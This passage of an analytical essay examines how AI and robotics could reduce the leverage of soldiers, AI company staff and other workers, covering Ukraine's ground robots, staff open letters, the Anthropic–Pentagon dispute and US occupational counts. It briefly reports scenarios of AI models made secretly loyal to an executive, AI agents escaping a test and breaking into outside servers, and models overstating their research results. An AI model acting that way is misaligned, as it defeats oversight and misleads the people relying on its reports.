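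The report recommends that no single person should control enough military AI to stage a coup. Several senior officials, and perhaps judges, would have to approve important orders. Armies would buy AI from several independent developers, who would train it to follow the law and refuse to help with a coup. Outside auditors would check it for hidden loyalties, and legislators from all the main parties would learn what the most advanced systems could do. In selectorate terms, these rules would put people back into the ruler's winning coalition, because each could refuse to cooperate.

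Davidson and his co-authors acknowledge that the safeguards have limits. Nobody has worked out what a military AI should do when officials disagree about what the law says. Strict rules could make the systems less useful, and a determined leader could remove many of the safeguards. Governments can also refuse a developer's restrictions, as the Pentagon did in its dispute with Anthropic. Even so, the safeguards might stop an opportunist who would seize power only if it were easy.

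### Robots at war in late 2026

The war in Ukraine is the best available test of how far machines can replace soldiers. *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (Farrell, 2026) reports that Ukrainian ground robots completed 31,398 missions in October, more than four times as many as in January. The vast majority were simple supply runs. A battalion commander estimates that robots carry about 80% of one army corps's frontline supplies, according to *Ukraine Commander Says Robots Handled About 80% of Frontline Logistics* (EconoTimes, 2026).

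Robots do much less of the fighting on the ground. Tencore, a Ukrainian manufacturer that has delivered more than 4,000 ground robots, said in July that only "a very small number" served in combat, according to Rozouvan (2026), in *Ukraine's Tencore says UGVs used in “small numbers” in combat roles*. One robot with a machine gun reportedly held a position for 45 days, though it needed maintenance and reloading every 48 hours, according to the Atlantic Council's *Ukraine’s robot army will be crucial in 2026*. A larger experiment failed when Russian drones defeated the robots in an attack described by Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*.

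People still control most of these machines. *Views from Ukraine on Digitalised Warfare* (November 2026), from the British defence institute RUSI, describes gun turrets that can in theory shoot down drones without human help. Ukrainian crews rarely if ever use that mode, because remote operators get better results. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) explains that autonomy is also difficult for ground robots, which need a lot of computing power to cross a battlefield alone. Putting the computer on board makes the robot expensive, and putting it elsewhere makes the robot depend on a vulnerable communications link.

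The robots also need many people behind the front. About 230 Ukrainian units were using them by mid-2026. Soldiers interviewed for Euromaidan Press's *As UGV adoption soars, Ukraine must write the playbook* (2026) said they lacked experienced instructors and spare parts. Units had to modify nearly every model before they could use it. Most units also steered their robots through Starlink, the satellite network owned by Elon Musk's company SpaceX. A general whose robots depend on a foreign company's satellites needs that company's cooperation as well as his soldiers'.

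Brigadier General Andriy Biletskyi, who commands Ukraine's 3rd Army Corps, has argued that units that make full use of robots could need up to 30% fewer frontline infantry by the end of 2026 and eventually up to 80% fewer, according to the Lowy Institute. In 2026, his corps regained 277 square kilometres, by its own count, in a counteroffensive called Operation Vivaldi. The operation included apparently the first air assault carried out entirely by robots, according to *Ukraine Counterattacked Under A Blanket Of Air Power* (Axe, 2026). But Ukrainian scouts were still searching buildings and clearing positions on foot that autumn, EconoTimes reported.

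### Robots in policing

Police have used armed robots less than armies have. In 2016 police in Dallas killed a gunman with a remote-controlled robot. San Francisco's board of supervisors voted in November 2022 to let police use robots to kill in extreme cases, but reversed the decision a week later after protests. New York's police tried a patrol robot in the Times Square subway station in 2023. It could not climb stairs, officers had to accompany it, and the city retired it within months. Drones can watch and follow people well, but they cannot handcuff them.

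Rules about human approval might preserve some jobs. A 2023 Pentagon directive requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that people can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it does not require a person to approve every attack. Even requiring approval for every attack would protect few soldiers' jobs if one officer could approve the actions of a hundred machines, much as Cigna's doctors approved rejections of insurance claims in about a second each.

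The war in Ukraine is an imperfect guide to whether a government could use robots on its own citizens. Protesters rarely have anything like Russia's drones, so robots would survive longer in a city than at the front. But a government that wants to keep order without a massacre has to arrest people, guard them and search their homes, which robots still do badly.

### How few people would be enough

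A government can make soldiers' refusal to obey orders ineffective long before it has replaced most of them. Suppose it employs 50,000 soldiers and police and needs the equivalent of 10,000 officers on duty to control the capital. If one machine does the work of one officer and every 50 machines need one technician, the government could control the capital with 10,000 machines and 200 technicians, even if all 50,000 soldiers and police refused.

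| Machines per operator | Operators or officers | Technicians | People needed | Refusals needed to stop the government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No machines | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 | More than 80% of the force |
| 1 | 10,000 | 200 | 10,200 | More than 79.6% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 200 | 1,200 | More than 97.6% |
| 100 | 100 | 200 | 300 | More than 99.4% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 200 | 210 | More than 99.6% |

Remote control alone changes almost nothing, because each machine still needs an operator who could refuse orders. Much more changes when one person can direct ten machines or a hundred, because the government could then keep all 50,000 people on its payroll and carry on even if 48,000 of them refused. Beyond that point technicians outnumber operators, so a government that wanted to depend on even fewer people would need robots that repair other robots.

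Replacing most soldiers with machines can give the remaining ones more leverage if they do something machines cannot. Suppose a government needs 300 operators, who each direct 100 machines, and 2,000 people to make arrests and run prisons. If it cut its force from 50,000 to 3,000 to save money, it would have only 700 people to spare, so it could be stopped if about 23% of those who remained refused to cooperate. A cautious ruler would therefore keep many more people than he needed, or replace the last 2,000 before dismissing anyone.

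These figures assume that those who refuse go home. If several thousand of them took their weapons and defended the crowd, the government would need a much larger force. It would also have to know in advance which 300 people would obey, and it might find out that it had guessed wrong only after giving the order.

### Relatives or a bonus

If automation put most people out of work, many of those protesting would be soldiers' parents, brothers and friends. Whether a soldier would side with them depends partly on who he expects to win. Let *q* be the chance that the government falls. A soldier who refuses loses *p* in pay and pension if it survives. One who obeys faces a punishment worth *g* if it falls, and either way he bears a personal cost *r* for attacking people he cares about. He does better by refusing if

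*q* > (*p* − *r*)/(*p* + *g*)

Suppose *p* is $300,000 and *g* is $100,000. A soldier who doesn't care about the crowd refuses only if he thinks the government has more than a 75% chance of falling. If attacking his relatives would cost him the equivalent of $200,000, he refuses if he thinks that chance is above 25%.

If the ruler spends $1 billion on bonuses for those who obey, 10,000 people would get $100,000 each, and the soldier with relatives in the crowd refuses once the chance of collapse passes 40%. If only 300 people share the money, each gets $3.3 million, and he refuses only above about 92%. Automation would therefore reduce the number of people who had to be loyal and make their loyalty cheaper to buy. Some people would refuse at any price, as Xu did, though he lost his career and his freedom. But a ruler who needs only 300 people can look for others.

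A ruler can also choose people who have no relatives in the crowd. China's leaders brought troops to Beijing from distant provinces. In 2011, Bahrain's monarchy suppressed an uprising with the help of its police, many of whom it had recruited from Pakistan and other Arab countries. Someone who steers robots remotely might live in another country and never meet anyone the robots confront.

Mass unemployment would give soldiers reasons both to refuse orders and to obey them. A soldier earning his extended family's only wage would hear about their troubles every day, but they would also depend on the job he could lose by refusing. Thousands of people would apply to replace any soldier who left. Conscripts would probably be more sympathetic to the public than well-paid professionals, since they come from a broader part of the population and have less pay to lose.

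Soldiers and police would probably keep their leverage longer than most office workers, because arrests, searches and repairs still need people. But they could lose the power to protect the public well before they lost their jobs, once a small loyal group could direct enough machines. As that moment approached, soldiers could become more willing to refuse orders because, like the police commanders in the selectorate example, they would have less future pay to lose. If *p* fell from $300,000 to $200,000, a soldier with relatives in the crowd would have reason to refuse no matter how likely the government was to survive.

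## People who run and staff AI companies

A government that replaced its soldiers with machines would still depend on the people who could change the machines' software. For the most advanced AI, those people work at a handful of companies. Founders and executives decide how a company trains its AI systems, who may use them and on what terms. Other employees don't make these decisions, but they have leverage because they can refuse to carry them out, quit, or disclose what they know.

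OpenAI had about 4,500 employees in March 2026 and planned to have about 8,000 by the end of the year (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic had more than 2,500 in August (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*). Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, had roughly 6,000 in 2025. Few of these people work mainly on safety. The columnist Olson (2026) estimated in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that the industry's safety staff might fit on one transatlantic flight.

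Executives need their employees less as AI takes over the work. Today a chief executive who wanted a model to be secretly loyal to him would need engineers to train it that way, and any of them could refuse or tell a reporter. Forethought describes how he might avoid that risk by first replacing the engineers with obedient AI systems, then ordering those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. Each generation would build the same loyalty into the next, until an army bought a system that was secretly loyal to him.

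The process could begin without any such plan. In another of Forethought's scenarios, a company builds an AI to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers want it to follow ethical rules as well, but managers argue this would make it less productive. The AI then carries out harmful orders that a person might have refused.

### What staff letters achieved

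Employees have tested how much executives still need them, mostly by signing open letters. In April 2018, more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter asking the company to leave Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify objects in drone footage, and to promise never to build warfare technology. More than 4,000 eventually signed, and about a dozen people resigned. In June, Google said it would not renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. The Pentagon continued the project with other contractors, and Google dropped the weapons pledge in February 2025.

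OpenAI's staff won a bigger victory in November 2023, when their revolt helped Sam Altman return as chief executive. The company had 770 employees at the time, according to Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*. More than 700 signed a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft, which had offered them all jobs, unless the board reinstated him and resigned.

In February 2026 the Pentagon was pressing AI companies to allow any lawful use of their models, and Anthropic was refusing to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Google and OpenAI employees asked their own companies to refuse too, in a letter called "We Will Not Be Divided". WrittenlyHub's *600+ Google and OpenAI Employees Just Signed a Joint Letter* reports 573 signatures from Google and 93 from OpenAI on 28 February, and Fortune (2026) put the total at nearly 900 by March. The Decoder reported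 that more than 100 of Google's AI staff also wrote to the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, to ask for the same limits.

OpenAI signed its own military agreement while the letter was circulating. HCAMag's *Tech sector rallies against Pentagon demands for AI weapons use* reported that Anthropic's rivals were pursuing or expanding defence deals. Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, resigned over the dispute.

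The largest letter of 2026 was "Pacing the Frontier", published in July. Its signers asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that became necessary (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Willison later reported 1,324 signatures. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Both companies endorsed the letter, according to Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

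| Letter | Signatures | Rough share of staff | Demand | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2018 | Over 4,000 | 5% | Leave Project Maven and never build warfare technology | Google let the contract lapse and made a pledge that lasted under seven years |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Over 700 | Over 90% | Reinstate Altman and replace the board | Altman returned and most of the directors left |
| Google and OpenAI, February 2026 | Nearly 900 | Under 1% of Google, 2% of OpenAI | Refuse the Pentagon's terms | OpenAI signed a military agreement |
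| Several companies, July 2026 | 1,324 | 5–9% of OpenAI | Government tools for slowing AI | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it |

OpenAI's board could not hold out against the 2023 staff letter demanding Sam Altman's return as chief executive, because almost all employees had signed it and they all had somewhere else to work. Altman and the company's largest investor also supported them. The episode is therefore better evidence that staff can protect an executive than that they can restrain one.

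Google employees who opposed the Maven contract won in 2018 with only about 5% of the workforce, partly because meeting their demand cost Google little at first. Early reports valued the contract at as little as $9 million. If losing an engineer cost Google $500,000 in recruitment and delayed work, 18 resignations would have cost as much as the contract was worth. Google gave up a larger opportunity that October, when it withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because the work might have conflicted with its new AI principles.

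In February 2026 the signers were asking for much more. A company that agreed with them risked the same government treatment as Anthropic, and a competitor could take any work it refused. Few signers threatened to leave.

"Pacing the Frontier" attracted executives because it did not ask them to give up anything immediately. The signatures are evidence of shared worry, but not of leverage, since nobody was withholding anything. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the remaining obstacle is that a company that slows down alone would lose out to its rivals. Mowshowitz concluded from Anthropic's stock market filing that the company would slow down only if the rest of the industry did. In September a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026) called on the companies to negotiate a joint limit on their pace that outsiders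 could verify.

### Dismissals and resignations

An employee can disclose a danger alone, but a company can retaliate against one person far more easily than against 700. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said it found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report. The company called this a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

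The researchers gave a different account in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that they acted within the company's rules as they then stood. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR, an independent organisation investigating how OpenAI's AI agents had escaped from a test and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. He said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. Balesni said senior managers knew he had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems' reasoning readable by people. Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting and opened a sensitive message by accident. She said she reported it within minutes and had already asked IT to remove her access.

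OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right. Either way, the dismissals could discourage other employees. The three researchers warned that if conduct the company accepted one month could cost people their jobs the next, nobody would know what was allowed. A California law in force since January 2026 bars large AI developers from punishing safety staff for reporting catastrophic risks to officials or to managers with the power to act, but it does not clearly protect staff who talk to an evaluator such as METR.

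The letter urged OpenAI to keep a promise Altman had made in September, before the dismissals, to let outside evaluators work inside the company. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR and three other organisations had begun doing so. The letter may have had little to do with this, since Altman had already made the promise, but it made breaking the promise more embarrassing.

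Other employees left by choice. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported a surge of public attention to AI risk that month. In the title of an appeal published on 8 October, Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research, told people who prioritise safety to leave the leading AI companies.

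The case for resigning is strongest while the companies still need people. A researcher who resigns takes away skills that are hard to find elsewhere, and can then speak more freely. But an employee can resign only once, and the company chooses the replacement. If the employees most likely to refuse a dangerous order all resign, those who remain will be more willing to carry it out.

Korbak and his two colleagues argued for staying at OpenAI, even after it had dismissed them. They described researchers inside the company as "a frontline defense against things going wrong" and urged former colleagues to keep holding OpenAI to its mission. Safety staff can see problems that outsiders might learn about much later or never. Their staying protects other people only if they still have access to that information and would act on it.

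### How much of the work AI already does

Employees can refuse only the work that a company still needs them to do. Anthropic reported in its October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. Engineers increasingly directed and reviewed Claude's work and wrote less code themselves.

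A company may still need its engineers even if AI writes most of its code. Google DeepMind reported in October that AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes needed a person to steer or contribute. If a person must approve or redirect most changes, a walkout could stop most of them, even if the strikers had written none of the code themselves.

In September, Anthropic published an estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work. The growth matters more to employees than the exact percentage because it suggests that the work only they can do is shrinking quickly.

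In October 2026, Epoch AI tested whether AI models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, achieved 15% of the human method's gain after thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results, so a company relying on the models would have needed researchers to catch the errors. Two newer models did better, but they had already seen the human method.

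OpenAI and Anthropic intend to automate some of the research their staff now do. OpenAI has an internal target for AI to do a significant fraction of its research by 2028, according to SmarterX. Mowshowitz describes automating AI research as the core of Anthropic's business plan and says the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't succeed.

### Why leverage could rise before it falls

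The last few experts could have far more leverage than today's research staff. Suppose 1,000 researchers do work worth $200 million a month beyond their pay, and the company would need a year to replace them all. AI then takes over most of the work and raises the value of the research to $1 billion a month, but 100 people still have to choose the experiments and check the results. If they walked out, all of the research would stop. Later, AI can do their part too, and the company could switch to it in three days.

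| Stage | People needed | Monthly loss if they stop | Time to replace | Ceiling per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People do most research | 1,000 | $0.2 billion | 12 months | $2.4 million |
| People direct AI research | 100 | $1 billion | 12 months | $120 million |
| AI can direct the research | 100 | $1 billion | 3 days | $1 million |

The ceiling first rises 50-fold, because each person's refusal stops more work, and then falls below where it started. Competition for the best researchers already shows some of the rise. In June 2025 Altman said Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million, although Meta disputed his account. Ordinary engineers earn much less. Anthropic was advertising base salaries of $320,000 to $405,000 for staff software engineers in August 2026, according to Fore.

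The 900 researchers the company no longer needed could weaken the position of the 100 who stayed, because they would know the work and might want their jobs back. If the company could rehire enough of them within a month, the ceiling for the remaining 100 would drop from $120 million each to $10 million. The company could also pay the 100 generously, as a ruler pays a small winning coalition, so that none of them wanted to risk a dispute.

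These experts could have only a short time to use their leverage. Like the crane operators, they would lose most of it if they waited until their replacement was ready, but the company might manage with other people if they acted too early. Executives would know better than most employees how close the replacement was, because they see the results of unreleased models and decide who else may see them.

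### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Executives who control a powerful AI system can try to use it as leverage over a government. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). When the two could not agree on Anthropic's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. The label restricted the military from using Claude and defence contractors from using it on Pentagon work.

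Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a court brief supporting Anthropic, although their companies were competing for the same customers. Anthropic brought two cases because the Pentagon had designated it under two different laws. In August 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The courts disagreed about the government's conduct, but both rulings can stand because they concern separate laws.

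On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the Washington case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), it argued that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that he had not provided the notice and chance to respond that the law required. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. The September ruling still stood when he wrote on 20 November.

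Losing the contract itself would barely hurt Anthropic. Its revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, by Mowshowitz's account, or about $200 million every 26 hours. The designation could cost it more, since defence contractors may find it simpler to avoid Claude altogether than to keep it out of their Pentagon work.

Anthropic could win little from the Pentagon as long as other companies were willing to replace it. If, for example, Claude were worth $50 million a month more to the military than it cost, and switching to a rival's model took six months, the Pentagon would have reason to make concessions worth at most $300 million. If every leading company refused the same uses, and the Pentagon needed four years to build an equally good model, that limit would rise to $2.4 billion. The employees who signed "We Will Not Be Divided" were asking for that kind of united refusal.

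The government could still coerce companies. The Defense Production Act lets a president require companies to put defence orders first, though using it to force a company to change its AI could lead to another court case. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer noted that the majority in Washington accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. A company that can change how an army's AI behaves has leverage over that army, but on this reasoning that leverage is also grounds for excluding the company.

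### How shares affect employees' independence

Shares make some AI company employees rich enough to leave but also give them a reason to stay quiet. SpaceX's listing left roughly 400 current and former employees with stakes worth more than $100 million each, according to Fore. Anthropic's listing in November created similar wealth among a smaller staff, and its founders have pledged to give away most of their wealth.

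Suppose an engineer owns $4 million in shares that she can sell, and will receive another $6 million if she stays for four years. Resigning would cost her the $6 million. If she disclosed a danger, lost her job and caused a 10% fall in the share price, she would lose $6.4 million. Selling the first $4 million beforehand and investing it elsewhere would reduce that loss to $6 million and give her something to live on. But if she persuaded the company to abandon AI, and its shares became worthless before she sold any, she would lose all $10 million.

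Anthropic has reportedly begun asking job candidates how they would feel if it gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. One candidate wrote anonymously that he admitted he would not be happy. Candidates' answers may reveal little about what they would do, since some spend more than $4,000 on coaching for these interviews. Amodei has reportedly worried about whether Anthropic can keep employees who care about its mission when so much money is involved.

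Pressure to raise the share price can also change what employees work on. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants Workers Focused on Revenue Growth Ahead of IPO* (2026) reports that OpenAI wanted its staff to prioritize short-term revenue over user growth as it prepared to go public.

Some employees are willing to give up their shares. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he believed this would cost him shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. After Vox published the terms, OpenAI said it would not take back former employees' shares and released most of them from the agreement. But Kokotajlo could expect to find other work, while an employee who thinks AI will soon end most paid jobs may see her shares as her family's last source of income.

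## How many people belong to these groups

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind together employ fewer than 20,000 people, while the United States has more than five million care workers. But many people in a large occupation may have no leverage. Judging the size of a holdout group requires knowing how many people do the work now, how many would keep leverage after automation, how many would have to join a stoppage for it to succeed, and how many dependants would share the benefit.

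These numbers can be very different. The United States has about 3.5 million registered nurses. Suppose machines take over most of their work, but the law still requires a nurse on every ward, so hospitals keep 700,000. Only those 700,000 still have work to withhold. If hospitals can stay open with 400,000 and nobody else can fill in, a strike succeeds once more than 300,000 nurses join it. But if the 2.8 million former nurses still have their licences and want their jobs back, the number who must refuse is

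*J* + *R* − *M* = 700,000 + 2,800,000 − 400,000 = 3.1 million

where *J* is the number of nurses in work, *R* is the number of available replacements and *M* is the minimum the hospitals need. A strike by every working nurse would fail unless most of the former nurses also refused to work.

The United States has about 2.1 residents for each worker. At that ratio, a pay rise for 700,000 nurses would benefit about 1.5 million people, including the nurses. If most other jobs disappeared, each nurse might support more relatives. More people would then benefit from a pay rise, but the nurses would find it harder to go without pay during a strike.

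### A count from official statistics

The main source for American headcounts is a monthly survey of households. Subtracting the unemployed from the labour force in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Unemployment levels and rates by detailed occupation, 2025 Annual Averages* gives these figures:

| Occupations | Employed in 2025 |
|---|---|
| School and preschool teachers, and teaching assistants | 6.8 million |
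| Care aides, nursing assistants and childcare workers | 5.1 million |
| Nurses | 4.4 million |
| Athletes, coaches and referees | 430,000 |
| Clergy | 410,000 |
| Artists, including craft artists | 300,000 |
| Actors, musicians, dancers and other performers | 290,000 |
| **Total** | **17.7 million** |

These groups make up about 11% of everyone in work. More than nine-tenths of these people work in care, nursing or education. Clergy, artists, performers and people in sport, whose customers have the clearest reasons to want a human, number only about 1.4 million. Many of them already struggle to find work. In 2025, 27% of actors were unemployed, compared with 4.3% of all workers.

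The count also depends on the survey. The household survey found about 2.6 million home health and personal care aides, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), based on a survey of employers, found 4.3 million. The employer survey counts jobs, so an aide who works for two agencies appears twice, whereas the household survey classifies people by their main job. The employer survey also leaves out self-employed people and those who work for private households, which on its own would make its figure lower.

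Neither survey covers the armed forces, which have roughly 1.3 million people on active duty and about 750,000 in the National Guard and reserves. The household survey found about 970,000 police officers, detectives and police supervisors, and another 370,000 people who guard prisons and courts.

Soldiers make up a larger share of the population in countries with conscription. South Korea had about 450,000 troops in 2025, or 0.9% of its population, compared with 0.4% on active duty in the United States. South Korea's army had shrunk by about a fifth in six years, largely because fewer men were reaching military age.

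Counting licence holders gives a much higher number of people whose jobs the law might protect. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Certification and licensing status of the employed by occupation, 2025 annual averages*, 21.6% of workers, or about 35 million people, held a government licence. They included 7.4 million health professionals, 4.6 million people in education and 1.1 million in legal work.

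But a worker's licence does not always keep machines out of the job. The 35 million include about 1.9 million people in transport and warehousing, and a truck driver's licence does not stop a company from using driverless trucks in Texas. Some people also hold licences that their current jobs don't require. Counting only licensed health and legal workers gives 8.5 million, which is a better starting point for estimating how many people are protected by legal reservations.

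### How the method changes the answer

Researchers have mostly tried to count the workers whom machines could affect. The number of remaining workers, who could be treated as protected, varies greatly with the method.

In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne had machine-learning researchers judge whether 70 occupations could be automated. They trained a statistical model on the answers and applied it to 702 occupations. It put 47% of American jobs at high risk. In 2016 Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn repeated the exercise using a survey of what individual workers did, and got 9%. People in the same occupation often do different work, and many in supposedly high-risk occupations spent much of their time on tasks that were hard to automate.

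*GPTs are GPTs* (Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, 2023) scores tasks by whether a language model could halve the time a worker needs without lowering quality. A task scores 1 if a language model alone could do this, 0.5 if the model would need extra software, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's score combines the scores of its tasks.

The half point matters a great deal. Suppose a worker spends 30% of the week on tasks that a language model could speed up alone and 50% on tasks that would need extra software. If *w* is the weight given to the second kind of task, the job's exposure is

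0.3 + 0.5*w*

If the cutoff for exposure is 0.5, the worker counts as exposed when the weight is one half, which gives a score of 0.55, but not when the weight is zero, which gives 0.3.

In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) used Eloundou and colleagues' scores to count exposed American workers, varying the weight given to software that nobody has built yet. They counted 36.2 million workers with the standard weight of one half, 5.5 million with a weight of zero and 74.1 million with a weight of one. No data can settle which weight is right, because the software doesn't exist yet.

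Mouchel and his co-authors also had seven newer AI models rate all the tasks again, using recent news and research, along with details of each occupation's working conditions. They then adjusted the scores to match recorded use of Claude more closely. The score for paediatricians fell from 0.48 to 0.05, and the score for paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86. With the standard weight, 30.1 million workers are above the line under the new scores.

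Another approach is to look at what people already use AI for, as Anthropic did in a March 2026 measure based on records of Claude's use at work. Language models could help with 94% of the tasks in computing and mathematical jobs, according to Eloundou and colleagues' scores, but Claude's recorded use covered only 33%. About 30% of workers, including cooks, bartenders and lifeguards, had jobs with no measurable use.

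Low use is weak evidence that a job is safe, because workers may use another company's AI or their employer may not have introduced any yet. Anthropic's measure also depends on the earlier scores, since it counts a task only if Eloundou and colleagues rated it feasible. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) concludes that such a mixed score is not independent evidence of how widely people have adopted AI. A separate Anthropic report adjusts exposure for how often Claude succeeds, which changes the ranking of jobs again.

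Surveys of what people want automated give another answer, which depends on who is asked. In Friis and Riley's survey, the American public considered 12% of occupations morally off-limits to AI. That does not mean 12% of workers, because occupations differ in size. For example, there are 1.8 million personal care aides and 44,000 athletes. In a 2025 Stanford survey, *Future of Work with AI Agents*, workers wanted AI to take over about 46% of the tasks they rated. This is weak evidence of how many workers would remain, because people can welcome help with paperwork without wanting to lose their jobs.

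| Method | Who looks protected | Share of US workers |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements of whole occupations, 2013 | People not at high risk | 53% |
| Survey of individual workers' tasks, 2016 | People not at high risk | 91% |
| Language-model exposure scores, 2023 | People at or below 0.5 | 43–96%, depending on the weight |
| New exposure scores, 2026 | People at or below 0.5 | 66–93%, depending on the weight |
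| Recorded use of Claude, 2026 | People whose jobs show no measurable use | 30% |
| Government licences, 2025 | People who hold one | 22% |
| Occupations in the count above, 2025 | Everyone in them | 11% |

### Why low exposure to language models is not enough

An occupation's exposure to language models is a poor guide to its exposure to robots. In *How exposed is work to robotics?*, Sartor, Seamans and Thompson (2026) listed 16 things robots might do, such as grasping objects and crossing rough ground. They had a language model rate how closely each one matched 52 human abilities, and used the ratings to score how exposed 774 occupations are to robotics.

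The robot scores ranked 22 families of jobs in almost the reverse order of an earlier index of exposure to language models. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.93, where −1 would be an exact reversal. The scores below are in standard deviations from the average occupation:

| Job family | Exposure to language models | Exposure to robots |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | 1.39 | −1.43 |
| Education and libraries | 1.02 | −1.45 |
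| Community and social service, including clergy | 0.89 | −1.04 |
| Protective service, including police | −0.33 | 0.34 |
| Healthcare support | −0.36 | 0.00 |
| Personal care and service | −0.34 | −0.06 |
| Construction and extraction | −1.33 | 1.12 |

Near-universal automation would involve both language models and robots, so it could affect builders, who look safe from language models, and lawyers, who look safe from robots. Healthcare support and personal care are the only job families with average or below-average exposure to both, which fits the idea that care jobs would be among the later ones to be automated. But an average score does not mean that machines can't do the work.

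Sartor and colleagues treat their scores as a ranking and an upper bound on what robots could affect. The scores don't account for cost, safety rules, whether today's robots can do the work, or customers' preferences. For example, a footballer's score doesn't measure whether fans would watch robots play.

### Why headcounts overstate leverage

Counting everyone in an occupation can overstate how many people are needed when only some of the work requires a person. AI can mark homework more easily than it can manage a classroom. If being in the classroom takes 60% of a teacher's time and machines do the rest, schools could teach the same classes with 60% as many teachers. They could instead keep every teacher and make classes smaller, but that would cost more.

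The 17.7 million people in the table of occupations, the 35.3 million with licences, the 1.3 million police and prison staff and the 1.3 million soldiers add up to about 56 million. This total counts many people more than once, partly because nurses and many teachers need licences. About 10 million people appear to be on two lists, based on the licensing rate for each broad job family and counting every nurse as licensed. Removing these duplicates leaves about 46 million people. Reservists with civilian jobs would add more duplicates.

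Headcounts also leave out people who would want these jobs after losing their own. In the four-country survey by Jacobs, a fifth of workers said they would keep their job even if offered a guaranteed income of 120% of their salary to leave it. The share was similar among people with low, middle and high incomes. If the other 146 million American workers lost their jobs and a fifth of them still wanted to work even with a guaranteed income, 29 million people would compete for the 17.7 million jobs in the table. This is only a rough estimate, since someone devoted to engineering may not want to care for children. Licensing requirements would keep many applicants out of nursing, but far fewer out of home care.

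The jobs also depend on customers having money. If the 17.7 million workers earned the current American average of $69,770, their wages would total $1.2 trillion a year. If people spent 10% of their income on human work, the earlier formula for spending on human workers implies that people would need $11.1 trillion a year from shares, land, savings or the state to support those wages. That is slightly more than the roughly $10.8 trillion that all employers covered by the employer survey pay in wages today. If people spent 30%, they would need $2.9 trillion.

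Some of these jobs are funded by taxpayers, so they depend less directly on customers. For example, about 1.2 million of the country's 1.4 million elementary school teachers work in the public sector. But governments raise much of their tax revenue from wages, so if AI replaced most workers, they would need another source of money to keep paying teachers.

### Estimates for each group

The ranges below are rough judgements for the United States. The high figures for workers assume that enough money remains to pay them:

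- **Care and teaching:** the high figures assume that a fifth of care workers have clients who would refuse a substitute, and that schools keep 60% of teachers and assistants.
- **Licensed work:** the low figure assumes that employers need only a tenth of licensed health and legal workers, mostly to approve what machines do.
- **Performance, art and sport:** the low figure is roughly the number of players on the rosters of the four biggest men's sports leagues, and the high figure assumes that a tenth of the whole group have loyal followings.
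- **Soldiers and police:** the low figure uses the earlier example in which one person directs 100 machines, and the high figure assumes that machines replace nobody.

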